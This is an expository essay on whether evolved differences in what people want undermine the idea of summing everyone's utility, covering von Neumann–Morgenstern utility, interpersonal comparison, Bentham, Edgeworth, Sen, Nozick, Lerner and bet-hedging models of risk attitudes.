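# Subjective utility and the case against one utility function for everyone

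## What do "subjective utility" and "one utility function for everyone" mean?

Utility is a number that represents how much an outcome is worth to someone. Economists use it to describe choices. Utilitarian philosophers use it to judge whether one state of affairs is better than another, usually by adding up everyone's utility and preferring the larger total. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person ranks higher. "Subjective utility" is the value an outcome has for a particular person, based on that person's own wants or feelings, regardless of its price or what other people think of it.

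People plainly want different things. One line of thought traces the differences to biology and concludes that they spoil the idea of a total. It runs in four steps:

1. Natural selection favours variation. Under some conditions it keeps the members of a population different from one another.
2. Some of this variation lies in what people want and enjoy, so people's utilities differ.
3. There is therefore no shared utility function, no single function that correctly describes what everyone wants.
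4. An aim such as "the greatest total happiness" is therefore ill-defined, because there is no one total to maximise.

This argument is reconstructed from work in evolutionary economics, biology, welfare economics and moral philosophy, and no single author makes all of it. Heller and Nehama (2021) give a formal model of the first two steps in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. They show that a population whose members differ in their dislike of risk can outgrow one whose members all share the same attitude. Later sections test each step, but whether the argument holds can depend on what "utility" and "a single utility function" mean.

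### Rankings, gaps and gambles

At a minimum, a utility function records the order of someone's preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers a week at the coast to a week in the mountains, and prefers either to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Such a function is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. It can't show whether the traveller's preference for the coast over the mountains is stronger than their preference for the mountains over home.

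A cardinal function also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. There was once serious doubt that anything in a person's behaviour could justify such a function. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how critics known as ordinalists wanted to give up numerical utility altogether, which would have left nothing to multiply by probabilities when someone weighs up a risk. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty could justify a cardinal function. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

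For the traveller, we set the utility of home at 0 and the coast at 1. We then offer a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that gives the coast with probability p and home otherwise, and raise p until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If that happens at p = 0.7, the mountains have utility 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Utility measured this way is called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

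A person's utility function exists only if their preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory. If they do, the function is "unique up to positive affine transformation", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. This means that replacing u with a·u + b, for any number b and any a above 0, gives a function that predicts the same choices. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Doubling the traveller's numbers and adding 5 puts home, mountains and coast at 5, 6.4 and 7, but the gap between mountains and coast is still three sevenths of the gap between home and mountains. That ratio reflects the traveller's preferences, while the numbers themselves also depend on the choice of zero and unit.

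So two people have different vNM functions only when no choice of a and b turns one function into the other. Heller and Nehama's model illustrates this. Three people who all prefer more of some good y to less might have the utility functions y, log y and −1/y. If each is offered an even chance of getting 1 unit or 4, the first values the gamble at 2.5 units for certain, the second at 2, and the third at only 1.6. All three share one ordinal function for certain amounts, but their vNM functions differ because they value gambles differently. Whether they have the same utility function therefore depends on which kind of function is meant.

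"Subjective utility" is easily confused with "subjective expected utility", a theory that Leonard Savage set out in 1954, in which "subjective" describes the probabilities. Collins's *Subjective expected utility theory* gives the formula as the sum of π(x)·u(x) over the possible outcomes x, where π(x) is the person's own estimate of how likely x is. Two walkers may both count a soaking as a loss of 4 and carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1. The walker who puts the chance of rain at one half expects to lose 2 by going without an umbrella, and so takes it. The one who puts the chance at one tenth expects to lose 0.4 and leaves it at home. They behave differently only because their beliefs about rain differ, so different behaviour is not by itself evidence of different utilities.

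### Choice, brain activity and pleasure

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reports a classification by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson of three notions of utility, each a special case of the one before. Representational utility, the standard notion in economics, describes behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the head. Substantive utility is representational utility that is also measurable neural activity driving the choice. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that is also pleasure.

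The best evidence for substantive utility in their survey comes from a study of two monkeys. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) offered the animals gambles over fruit juice, found the certain amount each animal treated as equal to each gamble, and used these amounts to work out a vNM function for each monkey from behaviour alone. The functions also predicted choices among gambles outside the original set. When the experimenters then gave unexpected amounts of juice, the firing rates of the monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the vNM curves. Two monkeys are a small sample, and dopamine's role is still disputed, but the result makes it harder to treat utility as a mere summary of choices.

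Robson and Robalino are more tentative about the hedonic notion, with good reason, since what people want can differ from what they enjoy. They cite a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman in which students in Ann Arbor, Michigan, expected people in Los Angeles to be much more satisfied with life, but students in the two places reported similar satisfaction. If a student moved to California on that expectation, the utility that guided the choice would differ from the utility they experienced there. In *Intraspecific economics*, the philosopher Schulz (2025) adds that a person may highly value calling out someone's racist behaviour even though doing so is painful. Schulz therefore takes "utility" to mean a person's evaluative outlook, of which felt pleasure is only a part.

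The four-step argument switches between these notions. "What people want and enjoy" in the second step covers both desire and pleasure, but "the greatest total happiness" in the fourth is about pleasure, at least as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, meant it. People could want very different things and still find it about equally pleasant to get them.

Robson and Robalino also explain why selection would act on utilities rather than directly on behaviour. They argue that individuals know their local surroundings, while inherited valuations carry the results of many generations' experience. In their example, option A yields 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, and option B yields 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. An individual with no built-in preference tries each option once, picks the one with the better result, tosses a coin if they tie, and ends up with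 B a third of the time. An individual born preferring A always chooses it and averages 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the experimenter, so those born preferring A take over the population.

This explains how wants can evolve, but not why they differ between individuals, because the outcome is a population in which everybody prefers A. To explain variation, the first step of the argument needs a further condition under which a population with mixed preferences does better, or at least under which selection fails to remove the mixture.

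A more basic worry is that people may not have utility functions in any strict sense. A forum post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, argues that the concept suits the design of an AI, which ought to have stable preferences, far better than it suits human beings, whose preferences shift with attention and time. Robson and Robalino would accept part of this, since in their model the brain's noisy utility signal keeps adjusting to the range of outcomes a person has recently met. It seems fair to treat a person's utility function as an approximate description that holds over some range of choices for some period of time. If no function described even one person, it would be trivially true that no function describes everyone, and natural selection would play no part in the explanation.

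### Three things a single function could be

The phrase "a single global utility function" has at least three readings.

"One utility function for everyone" can mean a shared function, one that correctly describes what every member of a population wants. Some philosophers think evolution supports this idea. Schulz quotes Alvin Goldman's hypothesis that natural selection has made human beings "hyper-similar", but doubts it because cultural learning has done so much to shape human minds. Whether two people share a function also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If two sisters, Ann and Beth, each want the last slice of cake, their functions are the same when the outcomes are "I get it" and "my sister gets it", but opposed when the outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Beth gets it".

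"One utility function for everyone" can mean a common scale, with a zero and a unit that make one person's utility comparable with another's. Schulz asks the reader to imagine one person for whom all states of the world are close in value to a neutral baseline of modest food and shelter, and another for whom every small departure from that baseline is a large gain or loss. The two could rank everything in the same order, and even make the same choices among gambles, but that would leave open whether one of them has more at stake.

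"One utility function for everyone" can also mean a social objective, which someone constructs from many people's utilities to rank outcomes or give each one a number. The best-known social objective is the sum of those utilities, but there are many others.

A person can consistently deny any one of these and accept another. For example, one of two friends might be terrified of heights while the other mildly enjoys a cable car. The ride would lower the first friend's utility and raise the second's, yet someone who knows both may judge that the first would lose more than the second would gain. Someone who makes that judgement denies that the friends share a utility function but assumes that their utilities can be compared on a common scale.

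Three colleagues choosing between two dates for a meeting may think it meaningless to ask whose preference is stronger and still settle the matter by majority vote. The vote gives them a social objective without a common scale. An onlooker could also accept that the sisters share a utility function, because each wants the same thing for herself, but deny that there is a social objective. On this view, the only rankings of "Ann gets it" and "Beth gets it" are the sisters' own.

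Given these distinctions, the four-step argument has a gap. Its third step denies a shared utility function, and its fourth denies a social objective, namely the total. But adding up utilities depends on a common scale, which the argument never mentions.

### Why rescaling changes the total

Because vNM utility has no fixed unit, which outcome has the higher total utility can depend on the units chosen for each person. Suppose person 1 values outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 0, while person 2 values A at 0 and B at 0.8. The total favours A, by 1 to 0.8. Doubling person 2's numbers only changes the unit, so person 2 still makes the same choices, but the total now favours B, by 1.6 to 1.

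| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8 |
| Person 2, numbers doubled | 0 | 1.6 |
| New total | 1 | 1.6 |

B now has the higher total, though nothing about either person has changed. More generally, if person 2's numbers are multiplied by a, outcome A has the higher total when a is below 1.25 and B does when a is above it, and neither person's choices give any evidence for one value of a over another. The philosopher Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the plain sum of individual vNM utilities is "not even well-defined", because the theory derives each person's numbers from that person's preferences alone.

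Adding a constant to person 2's numbers doesn't change which outcome has the higher total, as long as the same people exist in both outcomes, because both totals change by the same amount. Multiplying person 2's numbers by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking either if everyone prefers the same outcome. The choice of unit can change the ranking only when people's preferences conflict, which is when people want to use a total to decide.

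Greaves also points out that a weighted sum remains coherent without a common scale. Suppose someone decides to count person 2's original numbers at full weight. If those numbers later double, the weight halves to compensate, and A still wins. But the two people's choices give no reason to use that weight rather than another, so whoever picks it is settling the conflict between them by some other means. John Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument for adding utilities, leads to a weighted sum of this kind.

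The total is undefined because there is no common unit of utility, not because people have different tastes. Ann and Beth both value having the cake at 1 and going without at 0, so the total is the same whoever gets it. If someone doubles Beth's numbers, the total is higher when she gets the cake, so she should have it. The same problem would arise in a population of perfect copies. With a common scale, even the most varied population would have a definite total, although variation does make conflicts more frequent and comparisons harder to check. The fourth step of the argument therefore does not follow from the third.

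The example also works only because vNM numbers have no fixed unit. Someone who takes utility to be felt pleasure will object that doubling person 2's numbers misstates how much pleasure person 2 feels. According to Robson and Robalino, Bentham thought that pleasure would provide a basis for comparing one person with another.

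## What did Bentham want to add up, and did he think people were alike?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham described how to add up pleasures and subtract pains, first for each person and then across everyone an action affects. In the opening chapter, he calls a community a "fictitious body" composed of its members and concludes that its interest is the sum of theirs.

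### The procedure

Bentham names four things that make a pleasure or pain matter more or less to the person who feels it: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. He adds fecundity, the chance that more of the same feeling will follow, and purity, the chance that the opposite feeling won't, though strictly speaking these two describe the action that produces the feeling. The seventh is extent, the number of people who feel the effects.

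Whoever is judging an action lists every pleasure and pain it would cause one person, including the later ones, gives each a value, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. They then do the same for everyone else affected and add up the results. Suppose a village is deciding whether to allow a late concert. One resident would gain 8 from the music and lose 3 to tiredness the next day, which leaves 5. A neighbour who hates the noise would lose 4, and a third resident, who can barely hear it, would gain 1. The total is 2 in favour of the concert.

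Bentham didn't expect anyone to go through this whole procedure before every moral judgement or law. He thought people should keep it in mind, and that the more closely they followed it, the more exact their reasoning would be. To help readers memorise the list, he printed a rhyme that begins "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

Bentham's procedure does not require people to be alike. If they were, he could multiply one resident's balance by the number of residents and would have little reason to repeat the calculation for each person. He also remarks that people estimating the value of a piece of land leave out how intense the owner's pleasures will be, because that depends on how each owner uses the land.

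### Why the same cause pleases people differently

Two chapters later, Bentham turns to "circumstances influencing sensibility" and opens by observing that pleasure and pain are not uniformly proportional to their causes. People differ in how strongly they respond, which he calls the "quantum" of their sensibility. They also differ in which causes move them most, which he calls its "bias". One man may care most for the pleasures of taste and another for those of the ear. Two men who suffer the same injury may feel the same total amount of grief and resentment, but one feels more grief and the other more resentment.

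Bentham lists 32 circumstances behind such differences, among them health, hardiness, habitual occupations, money, education, climate and religion. Two of them, the "radical frame" of a person's body and that of the mind, are present from birth. He thinks that neither nature nor education explains everything, and that their effects are too blended to separate. Seventy years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he already held that some of the difference between people was inborn. The second step of the four-step argument, that people differ in what they want and enjoy, would therefore not have surprised him.

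Bentham treated these differences as information that lawmakers and courts need. Without it, a legislator might punish some offenders much more heavily than intended, and a judge might misjudge how much compensation an injured person should get. He thought legislators could allow for circumstances that affect whole classes of people in much the same way, such as insanity. Judges, who meet each person, could also allow for health, money and occupation. Neither could take into account a circumstance that nobody could detect or measure, except through some outward sign of it.

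Some of the outward signs Bentham relied on look like the prejudices of his time. He says women are generally more sensitive than men and the higher ranks more sensitive than the lower, but he offers no measurements for either claim.

### Dose and response

Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, separates two quantities in Bentham's procedure. The "dose" of a pleasure is its duration, discounted for uncertainty and delay. Its intensity is how strongly a particular person responds to it. Warke quotes Bentham's 1822 admission that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression", although Bentham thought the other quantities were.

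In Warke's example, two friends, Ben and Geri, can visit either an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which religious authorities have condemned, or a smaller exhibition of Ansel Adams's work.

| | Pleasure of the eye | Pleasure of friendship | Pain of impiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose at the Mapplethorpe exhibition | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Dose at the Adams exhibition | 6 | 6 | 0 |
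| Ben's response per unit | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Geri's response per unit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ben gets 0.3 × 12 + 1.2 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 6.8 from Mapplethorpe and 9 from Adams. Geri gets 7.2 from Mapplethorpe and 6 from Adams. Adams has the larger total, 15 to 14. If a town council were choosing for a population of only Bens and Geris, Adams would give the larger total if at least 36% of them were Bens. So people with conflicting tastes can still have a definite total, and the best choice depends on how many people have each set of tastes.

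But the total depends on a common scale. Warke scales each person's three responses so that they add up to 1, which is his reading of Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. Another scaling, which looks just as fair, makes the responses add up to 1 when the minus sign is ignored. Ben's numbers then halve, Geri's stay the same, and Mapplethorpe wins by 10.6 to 10.5. Warke's scaling is also hard to reconcile with the chapter on sensibility, because giving everyone the same sum allows for differences of bias but not for one person feeling more than another.

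Bentham had doubts about adding happiness across people. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, reports that he called the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum", an assumption he made but could not prove. Binmore also quotes, from later scholars, a passage in which Bentham says that one man's happiness will never be another's, and "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Baujard (2010), in *Collective interest vs. individual interest in Bentham's Felicific Calculus*, grants that it may be controversial whether the sum was his criterion, though Bentham plainly tells the reader to add in his chapter on measuring pleasure.

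Binmore compares the apples and pears to two thermometers that may be marked in different degrees, but Bentham's passage seems to be about people being separate. One twin's happiness is not the other's, even if they feel exactly the same things. Apples and pears can be added once they share a unit. If an apple weighs 150 grams and a pear 200, then 20 of each weigh 7 kilograms, however different they taste. Happiness could be added in the same way if it had a unit.

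### How difference changes the best division

Bentham expected fairly equal shares of wealth to produce the greatest total happiness. He reasoned that each extra bit of wealth adds less happiness than the one before, so a pound does more good to a poor person than to a rich one. Binmore points out that this reasoning supports an equal split between two identical people, and that Bentham thought it held much more widely than modern analysts would accept. The economist Arthur Pigou was more careful. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he claimed that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person raises total satisfaction if the two are "of similar temperament".

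Suppose instead that two people differ in how much they get out of the same income. There are 100 units to divide. Person 1 gets utility 3·ln(x) from an amount x, and person 2 gets ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises more and more slowly. We also suppose that both numbers are on a common scale, so that person 1 really does gain three times as much from any given increase. If person 1 receives x, the total is

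3·ln(x) + ln(100 − x).

The total is largest when moving a little income from one person to the other no longer raises it. An extra unit is worth about 3/x to person 1 and 1/(100 − x) to person 2. Setting these equal gives 3·(100 − x) = x, so person 1 gets x = 75 units and person 2 gets 25. In general, with logarithmic utilities, each person's share is their weight divided by the sum of everyone's weights.

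| Division (person 1 / person 2) | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts: 50 / 50 | 11.74 | 3.91 | 15.65 |
| Largest total: 75 / 25 | 12.95 | 3.22 | 16.17 |
| Equal utilities: 4.6 / 95.4 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 9.12 |

Person 1 was already better off under the equal split, and moving to 75/25 widens the gap. Making the two equally happy would require a transfer in the opposite direction, which would greatly lower the total.

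Tripling a vNM utility function changes only its unit, so these two people would accept and refuse the same gambles. They share a utility function in the vNM sense, but maximizing the sum still gives person 1 three times as much as person 2. The unequal division comes entirely from the assumption that person 1 feels more, which is a difference in what Bentham called quantum.

Differences of bias can have a milder effect. If one person loves music and the other loves food, someone dividing concert tickets and dinners between them can please both more than if they wanted the same things.

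### Edgeworth accepts unequal shares

The economist Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), saw no contradiction between measuring everyone's pleasure on one scale and assuming that people differ in their capacity for it. He took it as an axiom that one person's pleasure can be measured against another's, and suggested the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit for everybody. He defined a person with greater "capacity for happiness" as one who gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and also more from any given increase, and he accepted that such people should have more wealth.

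He looked for the best division by imagining that everyone has just enough wealth to reach the zero point of happiness, and then handing out the rest in small portions. The first portion goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure. The next goes to another person with the same capacity, because the first recipient would now gain less from it. This continues until a further portion would do more good to someone with the next-highest capacity. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

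Edgeworth doubted that any amount of refined pleasure for the few could outweigh severe physical hardship for others, and concluded that in a famine even unequal people should get equal rations. In the logarithmic example, however, the shares stay at three to one no matter how little there is to divide.

Edgeworth went much further in applying the idea, suggesting that differences in capacity for happiness gave a utilitarian basis for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex, and for giving extra votes to people with more of that capacity. He also argued that people below a certain level of capacity should have no children, so that later generations would be happier, though he added that this rule would need softening in practice. He reprinted the essay in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) and kept its warning that the principle "Every man, and every woman, to count for one" should be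 applied cautiously.

Edgeworth based much of this on biology. He held that capacity for pleasure rises as creatures evolve, and he cited heredity against the objection that people differ only because of their education. Like the four-step argument, he started from evolved differences, but he assumed a common scale and so concluded that maximising the total requires unequal shares. The four-step argument leaves out the common scale and concludes that there is no total to maximise.

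He had poor evidence for who has the greater capacity for happiness, and he conceded that some of his applications rest on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. He thought men had the greater capacity, whereas Bentham had thought women the more sensitive sex. The two ideas differ slightly, since Bentham's covers pain as well as pleasure, but the contrast suggests that both men were inferring capacities from the customs around them.

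### Sen's disabled person and Nozick's monster

Other writers have taken the same result as a reason to reject the sum. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any level of income. To maximise the sum, a utilitarian has to give the disabled person less income. With logarithmic utilities, the disabled person would get about 33% of the total and the pleasure-wizard 67%. The disabled person is then worse off both because they get less utility from any given income and because they have less income.

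Sen's objection applies only when the worse-off person also gains less from extra income around the point of equal division. He thinks this can happen, and that utilitarianism then makes the disadvantage worse. But someone who is worse off at every level of income may instead gain more from an extra unit. Suppose a disabled person has to spend 20 units on equipment before income does them any other good, so that their utility is ln(x − 20), while the other person's is ln(x). Total utility is then highest when the disabled person gets 60 units out of 100 and the other person gets 40.

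A defender of adding up utilities might reply that extra income for the disabled person matters more and should therefore count as more utility. Sen answers that utility would then record moral priorities already decided instead of describing how well off people are. Summing would become uncontroversial, but only because it would have so little content. He also denies that his objection depends on putting the worst-off first. The objection requires only that being badly off gives a person some claim to income, apart from how much that income would add to the total. Harsanyi, by contrast, maintained that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between different people's equally urgent needs.

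Sen also explains why maximizing the sum of utilities seems to lead to equality when everyone has the same utility function. Equalizing everyone's gain from the next unit then happens to equalize their total utilities too, which he calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". A shared utility function would therefore matter a good deal to a utilitarian who also cares about equality.

The philosopher Robert Nozick took the unequal division to an extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than other people lose by it, so maximising the total seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Raising person 1's weight from 3 to 99 in the logarithmic example gives a milder version, in which person 1 receives 99 of the 100 units.

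The monster is a problem for the sum only if its gains are larger than other people's losses, and comparing them requires a common scale. Someone who says that no total exists can't also object that the total would favour the monster. Because the four-step argument is that no total exists, neither Nozick's example nor Sen's supports it.

### Lerner's case for equal shares under ignorance

The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that a planner who wants to maximize total satisfaction should divide income equally even if people differ in their capacity for satisfaction, provided the planner doesn't know who has which capacity. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant".

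The two-person example shows this. The planner knows that one person has weight 3 and the other has weight 1, but thinks each is equally likely to be the one with weight 3. Each then has an expected weight of 2, and the expected total from giving x to one and 100 − x to the other is 2·ln(x) + 2·ln(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. Compared with this equal split, guessing and dividing 75/25 would increase the total by 0.52 if the guess were right, but reduce it by 1.67 if it were wrong.

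Sen later proved a more general version, which Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out with four assumptions:

- The amount of income is fixed, so dividing it differently doesn't change how much there is.
- Nobody's gain from an extra unit grows as their income rises.
- Social welfare rises with each person's utility, treats everyone's utility alike, and never favours inequality of utility for its own sake. The plain sum is one case.
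- Every way of matching people with utility functions is equally likely.

Thistle notes in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) that the assumption of equal likelihood has drawn the most criticism. The economist Jan Graaff, whom Stewart quotes, objected, "From absolute ignorance we can derive nothing but absolute ignorance". If the planner has no idea who has which capacity, it is unclear why the chance should be exactly one half.

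One response is to set probabilities aside and choose the division with the best worst-case outcome. In the example this is again 50/50, since any other division might give the smaller share to the person who would gain more. Stewart objects that this rule is extremely cautious, because following it can mean giving up enormous likely gains to avoid a tiny loss. He instead represents ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Equal division is then acceptable under a fairly wide range of decision rules, but some of those rules also allow divisions that seem very unjust. Graaff was therefore partly right, since ignorance alone doesn't single out equality, but Stewart shows that the planner still has some basis for choosing.

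Lerner's conclusion also weakens as the planner learns more. If there is a 60% chance that person 1 has the weight of 3, the best division is 55/45, and if the planner is certain, it is 75/25 again. But the planner would need evidence about particular people to justify unequal shares, because knowing that people vary isn't enough. Bentham had already warned that some of the relevant circumstances can't be measured.

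Lerner did not need to know whose satisfaction was greater, but he assumed that there was a fact about it. Lionel Robbins doubted that such comparisons have any factual content. If they have none, nobody has a weight of 3 or 1 that the planner merely doesn't know, and there is no expected total to maximise.

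## When does natural selection favour differences in what people want?

Bentham and Edgeworth thought some of the differences between people were inborn, and Edgeworth attributed them to evolution. Neither had a model of how selection would produce them, but economists and biologists have since built several. In the simplest models, selection makes the members of a population more alike, and it favours differences only under particular conditions.

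### Why organisms would have utility functions at all

Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows more about the day's conditions, so the owner does best to set a goal and leave the decisions to the manager. The analogy illustrates the claim that individuals who inherit a way of valuing outcomes can leave more descendants than those who inherit fixed behaviour.

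In the model, a foraging individual chooses which foods to look for and where, and each combination of food and place has its own chance of success. The individual's number of offspring depends on the mixture of foods it obtains. If the chances had stayed the same for a very long time, selection could have fixed the behaviour itself, including where to go and how long to spend there. When the chances change too quickly for that, a fixed routine goes out of date.

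Suppose it is best to spend half the day on fruit and half on meat. The rate of finding fruit is 0.6 in the wood and 0.2 by the river, and the rate of finding meat is 0.1 in the wood and 0.3 by the river. If the two places then swap their rates, someone with an inborn habit of gathering in the wood and hunting by the river gets only a third as much of each food as before. Someone who inherits a taste for a balanced diet, and can see where the food is, gathers by the river and hunts in the wood instead, and gets as much of each food as before.

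Robson and Robalino argue that people care about food, even though only offspring matter to selection, because an individual has too few offspring in a lifetime to learn from them which foods are good.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that a utility function based on the expected rate of producing offspring lets individuals adapt quickly to unknown odds, and that any rule that does best whatever the odds must behave as if it contained exactly that function. So if food and shelter lead to offspring in the same way for everyone, this account predicts that everyone has the same utility function. Foragers in two valleys would still behave differently, but only because their surroundings differ.

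### Why selection usually removes variation

Selection can remove a difference quickly. In Robson and Robalino's example of options A and B, individuals born preferring A have an advantage of about 7% per generation over those who experiment. At that rate, the first group would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 133 generations. This is directional selection, which moves a trait in one direction. Stabilising selection favours a middle value and makes both extremes rarer.

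According to Hunt and Jaeggi (2022), in *Specialised minds*, evolutionary theorists traditionally expected an inherited variant either to spread to everyone or to disappear. Personality differences then looked like noise around an optimum. Hunt and Jaeggi list four reasons why genetic differences might persist all the same:

- The differences have almost no effect on reproduction.
- Harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them, which biologists call mutation–selection balance.
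- A useful variant is too recent to have spread to everyone.
- No variant is best for long enough, or in enough conditions, to take over. Biologists call this balancing selection.

Only balancing selection favours genetic variation itself. The first step of the four-step argument therefore needs either balancing selection or a process, such as some forms of bet-hedging, that makes individuals differ without genetic differences.

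### Bet-hedging and shared risk

In bet-hedging, members of a lineage make different choices, so that one bad year does not ruin them all. Bet-hedging matters only for some kinds of risk. A risk is idiosyncratic if each individual's luck is separate, as when one forager slips on a wet rock. It is aggregate if everyone who makes the same choice has the same luck, as in a drought.

Suppose a gamble gives each individual an equal chance of having 4 offspring or an average of 0.25. If the risk is idiosyncratic, about half of a large population wins each time, and the population grows by a factor of 2.125 every generation. If the risk is aggregate, the whole population quadruples in a good generation and shrinks to a quarter in a bad one, so one of each returns it to its original size.

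More generally, a population's size is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each generation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and over many generations the average of the logarithms approaches its expected value. Long-run growth therefore follows the geometric mean, which for this gamble is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Autzen and Okasha (2022) explain in *On geometric mean fitness* that the type with the highest geometric mean eventually dominates. This result assumes a large population that can grow without crowding, asexual reproduction and generations that do not overlap.

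Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection favours individuals who are less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to aggregate risk, which is correlated across everyone. That still leaves everyone with the same preferences, but Heller and Nehama show that a population does better if its members differ in how much they dislike aggregate risk.

In their example, everyone chooses between the gamble above and a safe option that gives 1 offspring. If everyone has the same attitude to risk and so makes the same choice, the population's long-run growth factor is 1 whichever option they choose. If half take the gamble, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in a good generation and 0.625 in a bad one, and the growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

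| Share taking the risk | Average offspring, good generation | Average offspring, bad generation | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

After ten good and ten bad generations, the half-and-half population is about 87 times its original size, while either uniform population is back where it began. The less risk-averse half takes the gamble. (One sentence in Heller and Nehama's results section has this the wrong way round, but their introduction has it right.)

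The advantage depends on restoring the same mix of attitudes in every generation. Suppose 100 individuals start out half risk-taking and half cautious, and a good generation is followed by a bad one. After the good generation there are 250. If half of these again take the risk, the bad generation leaves 156. But if children copied their parents, the good generation would leave 200 risk-takers and 50 cautious individuals, and the bad one would cut the risk-takers to 50, returning the total to 100. Heller and Nehama therefore assume that everyone carries the same genotype, which produces different degrees of risk aversion in different people, so the differences their model explains are not passed from parents to children.

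Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, found the same pattern in simulations. Their organisms came in two forms. One multiplied quickly in good conditions and died quickly in harsh ones, and the other did both slowly. Each parent passed on a probability that its offspring would have the fast form, and this probability occasionally mutated. The two forms lived side by side even though, at any moment, almost the whole population shared the same inherited probability.

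### How far attitudes to risk should spread

A half-and-half split is best only for that choice. If the safe option gave 1.5 offspring instead of 1, the best share of risk-takers would fall to 30%. So the ideal population needs a range of attitudes to risk, with some people switching to the safe option as it improves.

Heller and Nehama's first theorem gives the limits of that range. Nobody should take the risk if its ordinary average is no higher than the safe option, and everybody should if its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe option. Here the ordinary average is 2.125 and the harmonic mean is 1/(½ × ¼ + ½ × 4) = 0.47. For any safe option between those two values, the best population is a mixture of people who take the risk and people who don't.

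The harmonic mean applies because an individual's offspring matter only relative to everyone else's. Suppose everyone takes the gamble except one person who plays safe and has 1 offspring. That is a quarter of the population average in a good generation and four times it in a bad one, or 2.125 times overall, so more people should play safe. In the half-and-half population, a risk-taker has 1.6 times the average in a good generation and 0.4 times in a bad one, and a cautious person has the reverse. Both types therefore have exactly 1 times the average overall, and changing the mixture brings no further gain.

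In the second theorem's best population, the most cautious member values a gamble at its harmonic mean, the boldest values it at its ordinary average, and everyone else falls somewhere between. These extremes correspond to the utility functions −1/y and y. The pattern between them is complicated, and people with intermediate attitudes would break the axioms of expected utility theory.

Heller and Nehama therefore looked for a simpler population that does nearly as well. They used relative risk aversion, a standard measure that is 0 for someone with utility y, 1 for log y and 2 for −1/y. They compared several populations with the theoretical best in a simulation of 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a randomly generated gamble.

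| Population | Growth lost, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|
| Everyone always plays safe | 29.8% |
| Everyone has relative risk aversion 0 | 7.7% |
| Everyone has relative risk aversion 2 | 7.6% |
| Everyone has relative risk aversion 1 | 2.1% |
| Relative risk aversion spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

A population with an even spread thus outgrows the best uniform population by about 2% per generation, so it would be more than seven times as large after 100 generations. It falls only slightly short of the exact optimum, and Heller and Nehama suggest that the mental effort of following that optimum would probably outweigh the benefit.

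### Doubts about the risk model

In Heller and Nehama's model, reproduction is asexual, so offspring inherit a successful genotype whole, whereas sexual reproduction reshuffles human genotypes in each generation. The model also includes only one risky option per generation. Real foragers might hunt, fish or gather, each of which can have bad years for different reasons. Heller and Nehama leave the case of several risks to later work.

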